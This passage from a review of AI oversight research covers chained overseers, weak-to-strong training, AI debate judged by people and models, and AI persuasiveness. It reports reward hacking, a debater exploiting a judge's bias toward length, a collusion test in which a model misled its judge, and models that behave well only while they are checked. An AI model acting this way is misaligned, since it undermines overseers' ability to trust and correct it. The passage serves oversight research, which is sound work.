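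The wargames have the opposite weakness. Better models didn't escape more often, but they were only telling a story about escaping, which may not show much about what the same models could do to a real computer.

### Chains of overseers

A weak overseer might be able to check the strongest system indirectly, through a chain of models. People could start with a model they trust and have it vet a slightly stronger one, which would then vet the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every step has to succeed, because a model that gets past its overseer will vet its successors. So the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances at each step.

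The following illustration uses invented numbers. Let *a* be the overseer's advantage, meaning how many Elo points the game gives it over an opponent of equal general ability. The overseer wins with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((gap − *a*)/400))

Suppose people want to cover a gap of 400 points, either in one step or in two steps of 200.

| Advantage *a* | One step of 400 | Two steps of 200 |
|---|---|---|
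| 0 | 9% | 24% × 24% = 6% |
| 400 | 50% | 76% × 76% = 58% |

Each shorter step is easier, but the overseers have to win twice. If the game favours neither side, having to win twice lowers their chance of success by more than the easier steps raise it. If the overseers have an advantage of 400, the chain improves their chance.

This formula is a special case of the model in the paper, in which both sides' ratings rise by one point for each point of general Elo. For that case, Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best when *a* is 0, and their calculations point to the same answer whenever *a* is negative. So a chain helps only if the task favours the overseer, and a small advantage may not be enough. At a gap of 400, two steps beat one only when *a* is above about 174 points, which means that an overseer has to win at least 73% of its games against an equal. If the advantage is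 enormous, the best number of steps approaches

gap × ln 10 / 400

This is about 2.3 for a gap of 400 and 8.6 for a gap of 1,500.

In most real games, the two sides improve at different rates, so the overseer's advantage changes along the chain. The paper's calculations for such games suggest that a chain stops being useful when this advantage, averaged over the range from the starting overseer to the final model, falls to zero. In Mafia, debate and wargames, overseers gain more from general ability than their opponents do, and the best number of steps increases with the gap. In backdoor code, the overseer starts ahead but loses its lead as the models improve, so two steps are best at moderate gaps and a chain no longer helps at large ones.

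A 58% success rate would be too low for a dangerous industry. Engels and colleagues mention nuclear reactors, for which the American standard is less than one core-damage accident in 10,000 years of operation. The two-step chain in the illustration would succeed 99% of the time only if the overseer's advantage were about 1,120 points, which means losing only one game in 630 to an equal. Even then, if people had to repeat the process for each new system, the chance of at least one failure would reach 50% after 69 repetitions.

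Multiplying the probabilities also assumes the steps are independent. If all the models in a chain were trained in similar ways, they may share a blind spot, and a system that found that blind spot could get past all of them.

### Students that outperform their teachers

A weaker overseer might also help train a stronger system instead of checking it. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI had a model at the level of GPT-2 label the answers to a set of tasks. They then trained a much stronger model, at the level of GPT-4, on those labels, mistakes included. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts that the stronger model didn't just imitate the weaker one, but recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between them. Burns and colleagues called this weak-to-strong generalisation.

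The measure they used is the share of the gap recovered:

(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the strong model's score when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap. Burns and colleagues adjusted the training to let the student keep its own confident answers when they differed from the teacher's, and on language tasks it then came close to the level of GPT-3.5. It did much worse at learning which chatbot replies people prefer, a task closer to what developers want from oversight.

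*Trust Functions* (2026) improves the method by using the teacher's internal activity to predict which of the teacher's labels are correct. The student trains only on the labels predicted to be correct, and in several domains it performed almost as well as a model trained on correct answers. Each student can then teach a stronger one, and the gains add up across generations.

This chain resembles the one Engels and colleagues describe, except that nobody in it is trying to win. The student already has most of the ability, and the labels only need to indicate what people want it to do. That is encouraging for a cooperative system that needs instruction, but the labels don't bind an agent with aims of its own, which could learn exactly what its teacher wants and do it only while the teacher is checking.

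### Debate when the judge lacks the evidence

In an influential 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, debaters argued about long passages that they could read and the judge couldn't. A program marked which of the debaters' quotations were genuine. Language models that judged these debates were right 76% of the time, and people were right 88% of the time. Without debate, the figures were 48% and 60%.

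Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. Khan and colleagues found that a stronger adviser made judges less accurate, because they agreed with it more often, while more persuasive debaters made them more accurate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites a 2023 study in which many people went wrong in consultancies because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent can point out that evidence.

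Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate more widely in 2024, with weaker language models judging stronger ones on mathematics, coding, logic and questions with images. Debate still had some advantage over consultancy, but a smaller one. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

Much of the benefit in the passage experiment may therefore have come from giving evidence to a judge who could use it. Quotations are also easy to verify, and a program checked them. A judge of superhuman systems would often have all the evidence but not know how to interpret it, and the 2024 results are much weaker on that problem.

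### What a critic adds

Experiments with newer models help explain why the results differ. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used programming problems and visual logic puzzles, and let the judge see both the problem and the proposed answer. One model proposed the answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. In the baseline, the proposer defended its answer without a critic.

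The judge's score gave equal weight to right and wrong answers, so a judge couldn't do well by approving everything. The critic raised this score in three of five pairings of models, by 14 to 16 points in the main tests. In the other two pairings, it made no measurable difference.

The critic was useful when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and this mattered more than a large gap in ability between debater and judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved 62.5% of the puzzles by itself, helped its judge a lot as a critic. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. But a model that solved 65% of the programming problems was no help to a judge that solved 52%, because as a critic it was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers. The judge also had to treat each objection as a claim to check. In the pairings where debate failed, judges checked less once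 there was a critic, and tended to summarise what it had told them.

When debate did help, it was mainly because judges approved fewer wrong answers, which is the error an overseer most wants to avoid. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings are too few to establish a law.

They also found that the critic's opening statement provided nearly all the benefit and that further rounds added nothing. The theorems about debate depend on many turns to narrow a dispute to one step. In these tasks, a single input that makes a program fail, or a single square that doesn't fit the pattern, can settle the dispute, so the experiment provides little evidence about arguments too long for anyone to read.

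### Training against a judge that doesn't change

All these experiments took the debaters as they were. Developers would want to use the judge's verdicts to train them, which gives a model many opportunities to learn what its judge gets wrong. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied this at Google DeepMind. (RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, means training a model on rewards that another model hands out. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task well.)

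The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 66% of the mathematics problems in the experiment. A larger model, here called Alice, started slightly below that level and soon passed it. When Alice earned a reward for every answer the judge accepted, its rewards kept rising, but its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell because it had learned to get answers accepted instead of solving the problems.

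In the debate version, Bob, the same model in another role, wrote a critique of each answer and received whatever part of the reward Alice didn't. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and that result. The stability matters more than the two-point gain, because when nobody knows the right answers, trainers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so don't know when to stop.

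But debate only worked after the researchers restricted Bob. In early runs his critiques kept getting longer, and he won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. Limiting each critique to 150 words solved this. Kenton and colleagues think that training with debate probably leads players to exploit the judge by default unless the rules limit them. The long critiques were easy to notice, but a subtler exploit might be detectable only by comparing the verdicts with the right answers, which nobody would have in real use.

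In another test they weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before it answered and limiting its verdict to fewer than fifty words. A single critique was then less effective, but letting Alice reply to Bob brought accuracy nearly back to the normal judge's level. So extra rounds can help during training if the judge is weak enough, even though Elasky and colleagues saw no benefit from them with models that weren't being trained.

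Irving, Christiano and Amodei hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, but some of the results here suggest that a debater can know the right answer and still fail to convince the judge. Bob learned to recognise Alice's mistakes when the researchers trained him on the correct verdicts, but he made slow progress when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the truth. This may be because the judge's verdicts changed too rarely or too erratically for him to learn from them.

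The experiment also included a mild test of collusion. Alice had instructions to give wrong answers, and Bob had instructions to steer the weakened judge to the wrong verdict. Both still received rewards for winning. During training, Alice came to ignore her instructions and solve the problems about as well as in an ordinary debate, while Bob continued to mislead the judge. Alice's change shows that rewards can override an instruction in a prompt, which is much easier than overriding a goal that outweighs the reward for the system.

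### People who know the system is usually right

Someone overseeing an advanced system will normally expect it to be right. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) examined how this expectation affects the overseer. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes.

In the first study, 192 people answered questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, and then discussed each question with GPT-3.5. They knew that the model was usually right, and its direct answers to these questions were correct 75% of the time. People were correct 55% of the time on their own and 71% after the conversation, so they would have scored higher by accepting every direct answer.

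Some overseers first read arguments for both possible answers, as in a very short debate. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong but gave no clear benefit overall.

The second study gave people much more time. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, showed each of them GPT-4's answers to 48 questions, and asked them to research each question online for about 20 minutes, or some 16 hours in total. Half of them also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Those with the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. The model was again right 75% of the time, so people were on average no more accurate after their research than if they had accepted every answer. They had also become more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

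An earlier, more hopeful result came in 2022, when Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a language model answered hard questions better than the people or the model did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. They suspect that many participants answered from their own knowledge when they could and otherwise deferred to the model, a strategy that improves on the model's answers only while people know things the model doesn't.

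Oversight sometimes succeeded in the first study, where people reached the right answer in 72 conversations about questions the model had got wrong. In 40 of these, they caught the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer by probing it in different ways, or did both. Recchia and colleagues doubt that looking for contradictions would work against a model with consistent but mistaken beliefs, or against a skilful liar. An overseer might learn more from the reasoning a model writes down before it answers, but OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra reported a "substantial decrease" in how well that reasoning can be monitored, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

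### People who start out wrong

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether debate can correct people's mistaken beliefs. They recruited 507 people and chose ten scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about. About half the participants began with a false general belief, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each arguing for one of two statements.

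Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, still only about eight points above chance. A single adviser, who argued for the wrong statement half the time, made no significant difference (51.3% before, 48.8% after). In a 2024 experiment, people who read genuine quotations from a passage hidden from them did far better, which suggests that evidence a judge can verify helps more than a good argument.

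An overseer could make better use of such judges by acting only on their confident verdicts. After a debate, 75% of the judgments people made with at least 85% confidence were right. But these confident judgments were little more than a quarter of the total, so the overseer would have to leave most questions undecided.

Results were mixed when language models served as judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's score from 85% to 90% but lowered the score of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 also did worse, though that drop could be due to chance. Developers who replace human judges with cheaper models therefore can't assume that debate will help the models as it helped people.

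### Judges that make the same mistakes

Several judges may do better than one if they make different mistakes. When seven judges are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 87% of the time. That falls to 70%, the same as a single judge, if all seven make the same mistakes.

When Carro and colleagues combined people's verdicts by vote, accuracy after debate reached 62.5%, or 65.3% with votes weighted by confidence. Voting among copies of Claude Sonnet 4 produced no significant gain, and neither did increasing the number of copies from three to seven.

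Discussion widened the gap between mixed panels and panels of copies. When judges discussed the debate among themselves, accuracy rose from 58% to 64% in panels of seven judges drawn from five different models. In panels of seven copies, it fell from 51% to 48%, a change small enough to be chance. Copies in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time but corrected a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In the mixed panels, judges in the minority were more likely to correct a wrong answer (27.8%) than to give up a right one (11.1%).

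The mixed panels were also more accurate to begin with, so independence may not explain the whole difference. But other work also suggests that independence matters. In 2025 Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that language models acting as judges prefer answers from models that make mistakes similar to their own, and that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as the models improve. If that continues, each AI judge an overseer adds will help less, and a chain of trusted models will be less reliable than the product of its steps' reliabilities suggests.

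### Systems that argue better than people

An AI system may also defeat a judge through persuasive skill alone. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations, that compared AI systems with ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the experts could choose their subjects, prepare in advance and win £1,000. In the last experiment, AI systems were about three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children.

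These experiments show that people can't rely on their ability to resist a skilled debater. They don't show that AI systems can convince anyone of anything, and the participants were not judges trying to find out the truth. When an oversight protocol has one system explain its own work to a person, no opposing system counters its persuasive skill. Debate puts the same skill on both sides, which helps only if the truth gives one side an advantage that the judge can recognise.

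The AI systems seemed to win by supplying more information faster. After coaching, expert persuaders could match an AI system limited to human writing speed and message length. Much weaker overseers can enforce these limits, since counting words takes no judgement. But the limits also apply to honest explanations, and Kenton and colleagues found that their 150-word limit could keep a critic from properly explaining a subtle error.
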